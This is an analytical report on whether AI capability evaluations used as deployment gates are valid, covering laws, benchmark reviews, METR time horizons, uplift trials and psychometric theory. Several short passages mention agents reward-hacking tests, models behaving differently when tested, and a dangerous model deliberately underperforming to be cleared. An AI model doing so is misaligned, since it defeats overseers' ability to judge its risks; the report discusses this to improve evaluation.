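California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. TensorFeed reports that it covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a framework that explains how they assess whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, such as an incident that kills more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage. When they release a new model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and explain how far outside evaluators took part. The law does not name a test or set a passing score. A company that ignores its own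 framework can be fined up to $1 million for a violation, which gives companies some reason to keep their frameworks vague.

The European Union asks for more. Its AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce serious risks, and the Code of Practice of July 2025 gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply. Under the Code, a developer sets criteria for acceptable risk in advance and goes ahead with a model only if the model meets them. The developer must also send the EU's AI Office a report on the model and, in many cases, bring in independent evaluators. The European Commission gained the power to enforce the Act's rules for these models in August 2026. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company uses its own procedures to meet the Californian and European rules.

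The Code also comes closest to requiring validation. It requires evaluations to have internal validity, meaning that they are sound in the setting where the developer runs them, and external validity, meaning that their results are a reasonable guide to how the model behaves elsewhere. Other people must be able to reproduce the results, and the elicitation must match what a person misusing the model could realistically do. But the Code leaves it to the developer to show that an evaluation meets this standard, and it does not supply an outcome to check the scores against.

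New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. That version banned the release of any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing to changes that brought it much closer to California's law. The amended act focuses on published frameworks and on reporting serious incidents to the state within 72 hours. Its main duties are due to begin on 1 January 2027.

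## What AI capability scores measure and what they predict

The European Union's Code asks developers to show that evaluation results hold outside the test, which takes more than one kind of evidence. Suppose a model does well on expert questions about viruses. A developer might conclude that the model can solve such problems, that a person with little training could do the laboratory work with its help, or that somebody will use it to start an outbreak. The score is direct evidence only for the first conclusion. The other two also require evidence about what happens when people use the model.

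Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement to Meaning*, argue that a claim needs more evidence the further it goes beyond what the test measured. If a system solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, it can probably also answer textbook questions on linear algebra. The same result is weak evidence that it reasons as well as a human expert, because reasoning includes common sense and much else that the Olympiad doesn't test. They would still use the test to support the smaller claim.

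### A review of 445 benchmarks

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, examined how well the makers of benchmarks (standard sets of tasks for comparing models) support their claims. They narrowed 46,114 papers from six leading conferences to 445 that introduced a benchmark for language models or substantially changed an old one. Twenty-nine specialists then looked for evidence of construct validity, which is how well a test measures the ability its makers intended it to measure.

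| What the benchmark's makers did | Share of the 445 |
|---|---|
| Defined the ability they wanted to measure | 78.2% |
| Gave evidence that the test measured it | 53.4% |
| Compared the models with people | 32.4% |
| Compared the test with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| Used statistical tests or margins of error | 16.0% |
| Used complete real-world tasks | Under 10% |

Almost half of the definitions (47.8 per cent) concerned abilities or qualities that people define in different ways, such as harmlessness. Many test makers also used whatever questions were easy to get. Bean and colleagues give the example of an exam that bans calculators and so uses numbers that make the arithmetic easy. A model's score on that exam would not show how well it handles awkward numbers.

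The lack of margins of error matters most at a gate. Under the invented rule from earlier, a developer adds filters if a model gets more than 70 per cent of the virus questions right. A model that would get 68 per cent right in the long run will score above 70 per cent on a random set of 100 questions about three times in ten. The developer could reduce this error by using more questions, but may not notice it without a margin of error.

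The review has limits. When two specialists read the same paper, their agreement was only moderate, at 0.524 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. The review covers papers only through 2024, and those papers show only what the benchmark makers reported, so a benchmark can be good even if nobody has written down why.

Tests of AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps, can have more basic faults. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) reports that a check of ten such benchmarks found flawed tasks in seven. On one set of airline bookings, an agent that did nothing passed 38 per cent of the tasks. The scorers of Army Alpha, by contrast, corrected for guessing. In other benchmarks, a language model plays the customer, and the choice of that model can change an agent's success rate by up to 9 percentage points.

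Caban also tries to put a number on the combined damage:

V ≤ V₁ × V₂ × V₃

Here V₁, V₂ and V₃ are the shares of validity that remain after losses from flawed tasks, simulated users and scoring, respectively. If those losses are 30, 20 and 25 per cent, 42 per cent of the validity remains (0.7 × 0.8 × 0.75). The formula is useful for showing how small faults add up, but Caban calls it a heuristic and could not estimate V₃ for any of the benchmarks he examined. It also gives each test a single figure, which cannot be right for every use of the scores.

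Other researchers infer underlying abilities from the scores, as Warne and colleagues did when they looked for a general ability behind the parts of Beta. This is harder with AI models because larger models do better at almost everything, so an apparent general ability may mostly reflect size. Statistical work in 2026 separates ability from size by treating size as one influence on ability and allowing for errors in the scores. This method predicts results on unfamiliar benchmarks better than formulas that use size alone. But it only predicts test scores from other test scores, and Beta's agreement with the Stanford–Binet had the same limitation.

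### Leaked questions and weak elicitation

Test questions often end up on the internet, and developers train their models on much of the internet. A model that has seen an answer may repeat it without being able to solve a similar problem, which researchers call contamination. If a model has memorised a share c of the answers and would get a share a of the others right, its score is

c + (1 − c)a.

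With a = 0.6 and c = 0.25, the score is 0.7, so a model that can solve 60 per cent of the virus questions on its own reaches the 70 per cent mark because of leaked answers. Leaks are more likely when benchmark makers reuse material, and 42.6 per cent of the benchmarks in the review by Bean and colleagues took at least some data from earlier ones.

One way to look for contamination is to compare results on published and unpublished tasks. METR (2026) did this for a model's time horizon, which is the human working time needed for tasks that the model completes half the time. About 15 per cent of the tasks were public. Leaving these out changed the horizon by no more than about 10 per cent for most models, but Claude Opus 4.6's horizon fell from almost 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes.

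The drop looks suspicious, but Anthropic said it had not trained Opus 4.6 on the public tasks. The drop came almost entirely from a few tasks in which the agent had to improve AI research code, and Opus 4.6 was also good at similar work elsewhere. METR thought the high scores were genuine. The comparison cannot settle whether they were, because the public and private tasks also differed in kind, but it does show how much a few tasks can change a model's result.

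Weak elicitation, by contrast, makes a model look less capable than it is. METR first adjusts an agent's tools on a small set of practice tasks, then gives the agent six attempts at each task in a larger set. Staff check whether the agent had enough computing budget and look for "reward hacks", in which an agent passes without doing the job. A score therefore depends on the tools, the computing budget and the testers' care as well as on the model.

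Contamination tends to cause false blocks, and weak elicitation tends to cause false clearances. A developer cannot assume the two effects cancel out, since it usually does not know the size of either. A model may also detect that it is being tested and behave differently than it would in ordinary use.

### METR's scale in hours of human work

METR built its scale by paying people to do the tasks. Most had attended leading universities, and on average they had about five years of experience in software, machine learning or cybersecurity. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says they worked under much the same conditions as the agents and knew little about each project beforehand. A two-hour task is therefore one that takes a capable newcomer two hours, though someone who knew the code might finish much sooner.

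For each task, METR averages the times of the people who succeeded, or uses an expert's estimate if there are no reliable times. It then fits a curve to each model's results:

p = 1 / [1 + (t / h)^β]

In this formula p is the model's chance of success, t is the human time, h is the time horizon and β describes how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half. The longest task that a model completes with probability p is then

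h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β).

The table uses h = 12 hours, about the figure for Opus 4.6, and an illustrative β of 0.6.

| Required success rate | Longest task at that rate |
|---|---|
| 99% | 20 seconds |
| 80% | 1.2 hours |
| 50% | 12 hours |
| 10% | About 470 hours |

Different decisions depend on different rows. A company that wants to leave an agent alone with its accounts needs a success rate of about 99 per cent, while a hacker who can try ten times and see which attempt worked might need only 10 per cent. METR mainly reports the 50 and 80 per cent horizons, and the other two rows are guesses based on hardly any data. None of the tasks used for these figures would take a person more than 30 hours, and models sometimes fail very easy tasks on which the curve predicts almost certain success.

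The curve can behave oddly for the same reason. METR changed Opus 4.6's record so that the model passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although this change could only improve the record, the 50 per cent horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Without failures on easy tasks, the best-fitting curve was steeper and reached 50 per cent at a shorter task length.

The human times are also rough. METR estimates that 80 per cent of individual attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80 per cent of expert estimates within a factor of four. In January 2026, only 31 of METR's 228 tasks took eight hours or more, and by May it was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

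The same increase in time horizon can be a larger or smaller step at different points on the scale, much as a year of mental age meant different things at six and at twelve. Fithian (2026) reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. It was therefore much easier for developers to raise the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

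The trend is more reliable than the individual horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human times in several ways, and the doubling time always changed by less than 10 per cent. But counting the people who failed raised the horizons by 28 to 47 per cent, and a consistent error in the human times, as large as the differences between people, would shift them by a factor of 2.3. Errors of this size are tolerable for someone following the field's progress, but they are a serious problem for a gate with a threshold of, say, 20 hours.

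In November 2026 METR published results on longer tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that models were improving rapidly at work relevant to AI research and that their abilities were getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the length of tasks that leading models could complete had doubled every four months on METR's original chart. Some of the new tasks would take people far longer than the old ones, and some abilities were still growing exponentially.

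METR also tested models on work that a computer cannot mark. Models were weaker at tasks that required judgment than at coding. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff did not consider any of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Models were improving at these tasks too. Claude Opus 5.5 and other recent models were "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, while models a year earlier had been clearly below it.

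The scale therefore supports a claim about self-contained software tasks with clear criteria for success. METR found similar trends in other fields but very different horizons, and it warns that an eight-hour horizon does not mean a model can do a day of someone's work. Most jobs depend on knowing the people and history of a project, and their results can't be scored automatically.

### Research tasks inside OpenAI and Google

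The companies have begun to publish figures on how well agents do the companies' own work. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had an automated "research intern" that could do well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's staff still set priorities and judged which results to pursue.

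OpenAI's November figures were less uniform. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents completed 46 per cent of research tasks of two to four hours without human help. They succeeded at 79 per cent of checks on training runs but failed 75 per cent of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a trained model. On the curve in the table above, a model would complete about 70 per cent of three-hour tasks of METR's kind. The 46 and 70 per cent figures are only roughly comparable because the models differ, but OpenAI also reported that its models did worse on staff members' real tasks than on METR's original ones.

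In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared the task length at which agents succeed 80 per cent of the time inside OpenAI and Google with the length implied by benchmarks. For the same models, the benchmark length was 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. For the strongest model available in September, he put the benchmark length at 26.7 hours, compared with about 12 minutes inside OpenAI and 9 minutes inside Google, which are ratios of 133 and 177.

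There is good reason to think the gap exists, but these ratios probably exaggerate it. Naam got the 26.7 hours by converting an index of many benchmarks into hours, not from a METR measurement. The 80 per cent threshold is also harsh for real work, because no agent can reach it if more than a fifth of the tasks that employees hand over are impossible. Naam discusses this objection. OpenAI's success rates for particular kinds of work are easier to interpret, and they suggest that a single horizon hides large differences between kinds of work.

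All of these figures measure what a model can do with little or no help. For a gate meant to limit misuse, the developer also needs to know what a person can do with the model.

### Novices in a biology laboratory

Virology has some of the most worrying test scores. The Virology Capabilities Test, which Götting and colleagues published in 2025, covers practical problems in virologists' work. Expert virologists with internet access averaged about 22 per cent on questions in their own specialities, while OpenAI's o3 scored about 44 per cent. Readers might infer from these scores that o3 could guide a beginner through the work.

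In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested that conclusion in a laboratory. They randomly assigned 153 people with very little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to two groups. One group, of 76 people, could use the internet but not AI. The other 77 could also use the leading models of summer 2025, including o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. Late in the study, they gained access to GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1.

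The participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They worked alone on five tasks that together resembled making a virus, and the virus they used was harmless. Nobody gave them written procedures or told them which materials they needed. The staff assessing the results did not know which group a sample came from.

Five people in the internet group (6.6 per cent) and four in the AI group (5.2 per cent) completed the three central tasks. The AI group showed nothing like the large advantage expected from the test scores, but with only nine successes the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent in the internet group and 40 per cent in the AI group. The results are compatible with AI making success anywhere from about a quarter as likely to 2.6 times as likely, a range that includes the doubling they had expected.

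The partial results favoured AI somewhat. The AI group got further at 21 of the 22 tracked steps, and 68.8 per cent of them succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55.3 per cent of the others. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.6. They did this analysis after finding that so few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the planned comparison.

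How people used the models helps explain the gap. Experts had written the benchmark questions in technical language, but the novices had to work out for themselves what to ask. For one task, the models frequently suggested the wrong materials, and the AI group requested the right ones about as often as the internet group. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. People who used the models more did no better at growing cells.

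Novices gained much more in work done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that, across eight sets of biology questions and computer tasks, novices with the leading models of 2025 were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet. Ten people without a scientific background did the written and multiple-choice questions, and 47 people with a scientific background did the coding tasks, so the estimate is based on few people. The models alone often did better than the novices using them.

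Anthropic's study of Opus 4 had found a 2.5-fold improvement in written plans. So the apparent benefit was large for questions and plans and smaller, if there was any, for laboratory work. The military's entrance test likewise predicted written examinations better than hands-on work. The figures 4, 2.5 and 1.4 measure different things and can't be compared on one scale, but they give a developer good reason not to treat a written result as a measure of laboratory skill.

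Reusing the laboratory result to clear a model released in late 2026 would also be a mistake, because newer models are much stronger and people may have become better at using them. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their estimate as a worst case.

### Medical advice to the public

Andrew Bean, first author on the benchmark review, also led a trial in which users got far less medical knowledge from AI models than the models contained. He and his colleagues gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical situations and asked them what might be wrong and what kind of care to seek. Some participants used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, all models from 2024, and a control group used whatever they would normally use at home.

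When the researchers gave the descriptions directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9 per cent of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5 per cent, which was no better than the control group. Some people left important symptoms out of what they told the model. In other conversations the model named a relevant condition, but the person did not include it in their answer. The researchers also had language models play the patients, but these simulations did not predict how badly real people would do.

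The models had nearly all the knowledge the task required, so a harder medical exam would not have revealed the problem. The trial provides little evidence about determined misuse, though, because someone planning an attack could spend months learning how to ask, while a member of the public paid to consider an imaginary headache may give up after a few messages.

### Software developers with and without AI

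METR found a similar gap in its own speciality. In a 2025 trial, 16 experienced developers worked on 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each task. When AI was allowed, they mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24 per cent, but they took 19 per cent longer with it. Afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20 per cent.

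At the time, the best models could complete about half of METR's one-hour tasks. This is consistent with the trial's result, because METR based its task lengths on how long newcomers took. The developers in the trial knew their code so well that explaining a task to an AI and checking its work could easily take longer than doing it themselves. The trial also gives reason to be cautious about evidence based on people's impressions, such as the estimates of time saved in Anthropic's study of Fable and Mythos 5.2.

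METR began a follow-up later in 2025 with newer models. Ten of the original developers returned, and they now took about 18 per cent less time with AI. Another 47 developers, new to the study, took about 4 per cent less. Both margins of error included no change. METR also had reason to distrust the figures because many developers held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. If those were the tasks where AI helped most, the trial underestimated its benefit. The military had a similar problem when it could study only the applicants it had accepted.

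A newer design avoids this by giving every participant AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which people were randomly assigned Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Each person had eight hours of their own working time to make the same AI training program run faster. People with Fable 5 got as far in about 4.4 hours as people with Opus 4.6 did in eight, so the newer model made them roughly 1.8 times as fast.

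In this experiment, the stronger model was also more useful, as the tests would predict. But the task was a well-defined optimisation problem, very similar to those METR uses in its tests, and two models are too few to show how much help a given score corresponds to. Researchers would have to repeat the experiment with several models across a range of scores to find that out. The biology trial can't show it either, because its participants switched freely between models.

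### From useful help to harm

Even a large benefit to users would not show how much harm would result. Participants in the biology trial did not have to obtain materials or equip a laboratory, and they worked on separate steps instead of completing a whole project. A real attacker would have to do all of that without attracting attention, but might also have more money, more time and some training. The trial could overestimate or underestimate the danger, and it did not measure how many people would want to try.

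A cybersecurity test is closer to the harm it is supposed to help prevent, because an agent may not need a skilled person's help and, as OpenAI found, can reach outside systems during the test itself. A biological evaluation that consists of written answers is much further from the harm, so a developer needs more evidence before relying on it.

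## Whether a gate may be used before it is validated

Developers already use these evaluations at their gates. Much of the missing evidence will take years to collect, and some may never exist, but a developer that stopped using its unvalidated tests would still have to decide whether to deploy each new model. Whether it should rely on a test in the meantime depends on which evidence is missing and how much harm wrong decisions at the gate would do.

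### From a model's answers to a decision

Michael Kane, an American specialist in educational measurement, treats validation as checking an argument. The test's user first writes down every claim that leads from the answers to the decision, then looks for evidence on each one. A deployment gate needs at least four such claims. Suppose a model answers 74 of the 100 virus questions correctly, and the invented rule requires filters for any model that scores above 70 per cent.

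| Step | What the developer claims | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| From answers to score | 74 is a fair record of what the model can do on these questions | A checked answer key, a search for leaked questions, proper elicitation |
| From score to general ability | The model would do about as well on other practical questions about viruses | New questions from other writers, a margin of error |
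| From ability to risk in use | Some people could do much more harm with this model than without it | Uplift studies, laboratory trials, attempts to get round the safeguards |
| From risk to decision | Adding the filters does more good than harm | The cost of each kind of mistake, and how far the filters would reduce the risk |

Strong evidence for one step of the argument can't make up for weak evidence for another. If nobody knows whether skill at these questions makes an attack more likely, adding another thousand questions won't strengthen the argument. The Army psychologists' follow-up of officer candidates connected Alpha scores with an outcome, but they did not estimate how much worse it was to lose a good officer than to waste a training place. A strict cut-off would therefore still have lacked support at the last step.

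A developer also needs different arguments to act on low and high scores. To clear a model that scores 40, the developer must show that the model could not have done better and that a model this weak at the questions would be of little use to an attacker. To restrict a model that scores 74, the developer must show that a model this good at the questions would be of real use to an attacker. Evidence for one of these claims may be irrelevant to the other.

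A developer could in principle skip the step about general ability. Salaudeen and colleagues distinguish claims that depend on an abstract ability, such as reasoning, from direct claims about something researchers can observe. If trials with a dozen models showed how much more novices achieved in the laboratory for every extra 10 points on the virus test, the developer could use the score as a predictor without deciding whether any model understands virology. The military's Job Performance Measurement Project did something similar, but with thousands of recruits rather than a dozen models.

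The same researchers point out that Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act refers to benchmarks as indicators for classifying models by systemic risk, and that models in the higher class are subject to many more obligations. They warn that the classification may mean little and give people a false sense of security if the benchmarks do not capture the risk.

### Whether validity belongs to the test or to its use

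Kane, like the *Standards*, judges validity separately for each use of a score. Other psychologists do not, and the disagreement affects what a test maker can promise a developer.

In 1955 Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed a way to validate tests of qualities that have no single criterion. They defined such a quality by its place in a "nomological network", a set of predicted relations to other qualities and to things people can observe. For example, skill in practical virology should correlate with skill at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, and less strongly with skill at writing verse. It should also be greater in models trained on biology papers than in models trained without them. Scores that fit these predictions are evidence for both the test and the theory behind it.

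*Construct Validity* (Dell and Rambachan, 2026), a lecture for economists, turns the network into a set of numerical conditions. The researcher sets a minimum correlation with related measures, a maximum correlation with unrelated ones, and a minimum gap between groups that ought to differ. The researcher then keeps every candidate test that meets all the conditions and reports the whole range of answers those tests give. Suppose three virus tests meet the conditions, and a model scores 62, 71 and 78 per cent of an expert's level on them. If the threshold is 70 per cent, the tests don't settle whether the model reaches it, and a developer that published only the 62 would be hiding this.

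The condition about unrelated measures is hard to apply to AI. A good virology test may correlate strongly with a poetry test simply because larger models score higher on both.

Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, give a much simpler definition. A test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the results. A thermometer is valid because temperature exists and changes in it make the mercury rise or fall. This is true in a kitchen or a hospital, however the reading is used.

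On this view, the Army could have made the Stanford–Binet invalid by testing men whose scores depended mainly on how much English they knew, but not just by giving the results to a personnel officer. Likewise, a developer could have a valid test of virology and still base a foolish gate on it. The maker of the test could finish validating it and sell it as valid, but the developer would still have to defend its decision separately.

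Cizek, in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, recommends splitting the work in roughly this way. He argues that people have used the word "validity" for two incompatible concerns, the support for what a score means and the support for how it is used. Separating them is practical because weighing the consequences of delaying a model takes different skills from measurement. But a developer that hears "this test is valid" may suppose that somebody has already justified its gate. The gate needs the same amount of evidence under either definition of validity.

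Borsboom's definition is also hard to apply to AI models. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, doubts that anyone can yet say what it would mean for a model to possess reasoning as an internal attribute. Researchers who study the inner workings of models have mostly traced narrow things, such as how a model adds numbers or represents the Golden Gate Bridge. Freiesleben prefers Cronbach and Meehl's nomological network. He objects that Kane's argument about what follows from a score gives little help in working out what the score measures.

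That is a fair complaint about research on reasoning, but it matters less for a gate. Freiesleben himself writes that the network approach would benefit from Kane's ideas once attention shifts to the legal or ethical implications of scores. A developer can use a network to support the step from score to general ability, but can't determine from it whether to release the model.

Dell and Rambachan warn that even a measure validated when it only described people may lose its validity once decisions depend on it, because people change their behaviour to suit the measure. Binet expected parents to do this, and the military found recruiters doing it. A developer that trains a model on questions like those at the gate may raise the score without changing how dangerous the model is, or lower the score by teaching the model to avoid the subject. The scores would then partly reflect something other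 than the ability, which would also count against the test's validity on Borsboom's definition.

### Borrowing evidence from other settings

Nobody can run a full laboratory trial for every new model, so developers will have to use evidence from earlier models. Personnel psychologists have argued about reusing evidence in this way since the 1970s.

They had noticed that the same test predicted performance well in one company and badly in the next, and many concluded that every employer needed its own study. Frank Schmidt and John Hunter argued that much of this variation was an illusion. Most studies were small, and the correlation in a small study varies a good deal by chance, with a standard error of about

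(1 − r²) / √(n − 1),

where r is the true correlation and n is the number of employees. Suppose the true correlation is 0.3 in every company and each company studies 50 people. The standard error is 0.13, so 95 per cent of the companies will get a result between about 0.05 and 0.55. One manager will think the test useless, another will think it excellent, and both have the same test and the same kind of workforce. Schmidt and Hunter therefore pooled the studies, corrected the average for range restriction and for unreliable ratings of performance, and applied the result to new workplaces. Psychologists call this validity generalisation.

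Their 1998 summary put the correlation between general mental ability and job performance at 0.51, and thousands of later publications cited it. In *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*, Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2021) found that such summaries had corrected too much, and they estimated the correlation at 0.31. They admitted that they had used the faulty methods themselves and taught them to their students.

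Earlier researchers mistakenly took the correction for range restriction from studies of applicants and applied it to every study. Studies of applicants test them and follow those who get the job. If the employer hires the top half on the test itself, the standard deviation of the scores falls to about 0.6 of its original size, and the correction is large. Most studies, though, test current employees, whom the company hired on some other basis, such as an interview. If the interview correlates with the test at no more than 0.5, the standard deviation usually stays above 0.9 of its original size. The correction raises an observed correlation of 0.25 to 0.40 in the first case but only to 0.28 in the second.

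Sackett and colleagues accept that larger corrections are right in some studies of existing staff, for example where the company hired them using an earlier version of the same test, but they think such cases are uncommon. Their ranking of selection methods is much like the earlier one, with mostly the same methods near the top and structured interviews now first. They concluded that selection tests remain useful but predict less well than psychologists had believed.

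Pooling would help with AI trials too. The trial with 153 novices was small enough for its result to be compatible with quite different effects, so pooling several trials would be better than treating each as a discovery about one model. But Schmidt and Hunter averaged over familiar kinds of workplace. A developer that applies a trial of 2025 models to a much stronger model from 2026 is extrapolating beyond the models tested, and no amount of pooling makes that safe. A correction borrowed from one model can also be wrong for another. If better elicitation raised one model's score by 20 points, adding 20 points to every other model's score would repeat the error that Sackett and colleagues found.

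In the US, the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures of 1978 set conditions for relying on validity studies done by others. The relevant headings in the Code of Federal Regulations include validity evidence, job similarity and evidence of fairness. For AI, the equivalent of a similar job would be a similar model with similar users and safeguards.

### How often a gate goes wrong

Suppose that 5 of every 100 models are too dangerous to release, and that a test is right 80 per cent of the time on both dangerous and safe models. (Both figures are invented. Nobody knows the true ones for any real gate.)

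| | Too dangerous | Safe enough | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The test flags the model | 4 | 19 | 23 |
| The test clears the model | 1 | 76 | 77 |
| Total | 5 | 95 | 100 |

A developer that follows the test makes 19 false blocks and 1 false clearance. As with the low scorers in the hypothetical Army camp, most of the flags are false alarms. A flagged model's chance of being dangerous is not 80 per cent but 4 in 23, or about 17 per cent. The general formula is

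share of flagged models that are dangerous = bs / [bs + (1 − b)(1 − c)],

where b is the share of all models that are dangerous, s is the share of dangerous models that the test flags, and c is the share of safe models that it clears. If half of all models were dangerous, the same test would flag 50, and 40 of those really would be dangerous.

Meehl and Rosen (1955), in *Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores*, warned clinical psychologists about this. According to *Equating Inverse Probabilities in Implicit Personality Judgments*, they had noticed that their colleagues tended to confuse how often patients with a condition show a sign with how often people who show the sign have the condition. They also wanted a test to produce more correct decisions than psychologists could make from the base rate alone. The gate in the table fails that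 standard because it gives the correct decision for 80 models, while releasing every model without a test would be correct for 95.

Of course, this counts a false block and a false clearance as equally bad, which hardly anyone believes. Let p be the probability that a model will do the harm if the developer releases it, L the loss if that happens, and C the cost of holding the model back until it is safe. Releasing the model has an expected loss of p × L, and blocking it costs C. The developer should therefore block the model when

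pL > C, or p > C / L.

If a delay costs $50 million and the harm would cost $1 billion, the developer should block any model with more than a 5 per cent chance of doing the harm. In the example, a flagged model has a 17 per cent chance and a cleared one has a 1.3 per cent chance, so the developer should block flagged models and release cleared ones. The next table gives the total cost for all 100 models, with the cost of one delay counted as 1.

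| Loss from one dangerous release | Release everything | Block everything | Follow the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25 | 100 | 28 |
| 20 | 100 | 100 | 43 |
| 100 | 500 | 100 | 123 |

The test is useful only in the middle row. If the loss is small, a 17 per cent risk is too low to justify blocking a model, and if the loss is very large, even a 1.3 per cent risk is too high to accept. Whether an imperfect test is good enough for a gate therefore depends on the size of the possible loss as well as on the test.

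If a delay costs $100 million and a pandemic would cost $10 trillion, the developer should block any model with more than a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing one. A test that is right 80 per cent of the time cannot lower the probability from 5 per cent to anywhere near that level. The developer would need other evidence that the probability was tiny before the test, such as evidence that few people want to start a pandemic and that most of those who do would fail anyway.

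The rule also assumes that delay removes the danger. If a competitor is about to release a similar model, delay might remove only half the danger. The developer should then block only if p is greater than C / (0.5 × L), which doubles the probability needed to justify blocking. Companies have an interest in believing that delay achieves little, so outsiders should want evidence when a company makes this argument.

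### Recruits and models

A low score counted against a recruit, but on a test for dangerous abilities it helps to clear a model. The Army might have lost a good soldier because he misheard the instructions, whereas the public may get a dangerous model because somebody set up its tools badly for the test. A developer with a product to sell also gains from a low score on a virus test, while an Army examiner gained nothing from a recruit's low score.

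The Army's plan to retest its lowest scorers is still worth copying, but for the opposite reason. Suppose the developer gives the 77 cleared models a second test that is also right 80 per cent of the time. If the two tests' errors are unrelated, the second has an 80 per cent chance of catching the remaining dangerous model, though it will also flag about 15 more safe ones. If the dangerous model did badly on purpose and does so again, the second test will miss it and still flag about 15 safe models. The second test therefore has to work differently from the first, as the Army's individual examinations did.

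A bigger difference is the number of cases. The Army tested about 1.7 million men and could see within months who had passed officer training. Developers have released far fewer models, and the outcome they fear most is rare. Suppose a company has released 40 models without a disaster. If each release had the same chance p of disaster, and the releases were independent, the chance of 40 safe releases was (1 − p)⁴⁰, which is still 5 per cent when p is about 0.072. So 40 safe releases in a row are compatible with a disaster rate of about 7 per cent, and the company would need about 300 to lower that figure to 1 per cent.

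The record is weaker than that, because the releases were not 40 draws from the same population. The latest model is usually the most capable, and the earlier ones may have been safe only because they were too weak to be of use. But each release has many users, so a developer can learn quickly about common harms. It can count how often people try to get round the filters and how often they succeed. These counts help somewhat in estimating risk from a model's ability, just as near misses help an airline that has never had a crash estimate its risk of one.

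If a developer blocks a model and no catastrophe follows, it can't tell whether the block prevented one. Employers likewise can't see how rejected applicants would have performed, and the military found out only because its scoring error of 1976 admitted some people it would otherwise have rejected. No sensible developer would release some of its blocked models at random to learn what would happen. A developer can run trials with harmless organisms, and it can watch what happens if another company releases a similarly capable model with fewer restrictions. Such a release would be informative, but developers can't count on one.

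Models also change faster than recruits did. A developer may replace a model within weeks or give it new tools that make its old score obsolete. But models are much easier to test. Freiesleben observes that psychologists struggle to test the same people on many different qualities, whereas giving the same model additional tasks is easy. A developer can also run identical copies of a model with different instructions, which the Army could not do with a recruit who had misunderstood the number series. If a model gets 70 per cent right, the standard error is 4.6 percentage points with 100 questions and 0.9 with 2,500. This additional testing strengthens the steps from answers to general ability, but it does almost nothing for the later steps, where the evidence for AI gates is weakest.

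### Validating the gate first

The strictest position is that nobody should base a decision on a test that hasn't been validated for that decision. The American military now comes close to this with its list of validated and approved uses for the ASVAB. The Uniform Guidelines took a similar position on hiring. Their section *No assumption of validity* (2016), in the Code of Federal Regulations, rules out a test's general reputation, its name and its publisher's promotional literature as substitutes for evidence of validity. Brigham's ranking of immigrants is a good argument for such a rule.

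For AI, the strict position has two serious problems. The first is that validation never quite finishes, as Salaudeen and colleagues say of intelligence tests, which researchers are still trying to improve after more than a century. Somebody would therefore have to decide how much evidence is enough to start using a gate. The second is that a developer without a gate still has to decide which models to release. It releases everything, blocks everything or relies on its executives' impressions, and nobody has validated those methods either. In the middle row of the cost table, a test that caught only 3 of the 5 dangerous models would bring the total cost to 62, still well below the 100 for releasing or blocking everything.

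The strict position is most convincing where the test would replace something safer, because an unvalidated test is a much better reason for adding a safeguard than for removing one. Suppose a developer that would otherwise have restricted every new model instead releases those that pass a test which flags one model in five regardless of danger. If each dangerous release counts as a loss of 100, the developer's total loss rises from 100 to 420.

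### Provisional gates with wide margins

A developer can act on incomplete evidence by choosing to risk the mistake with less serious consequences. Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI did it with cyber risk, although neither company had shown that its tests predicted real attacks.

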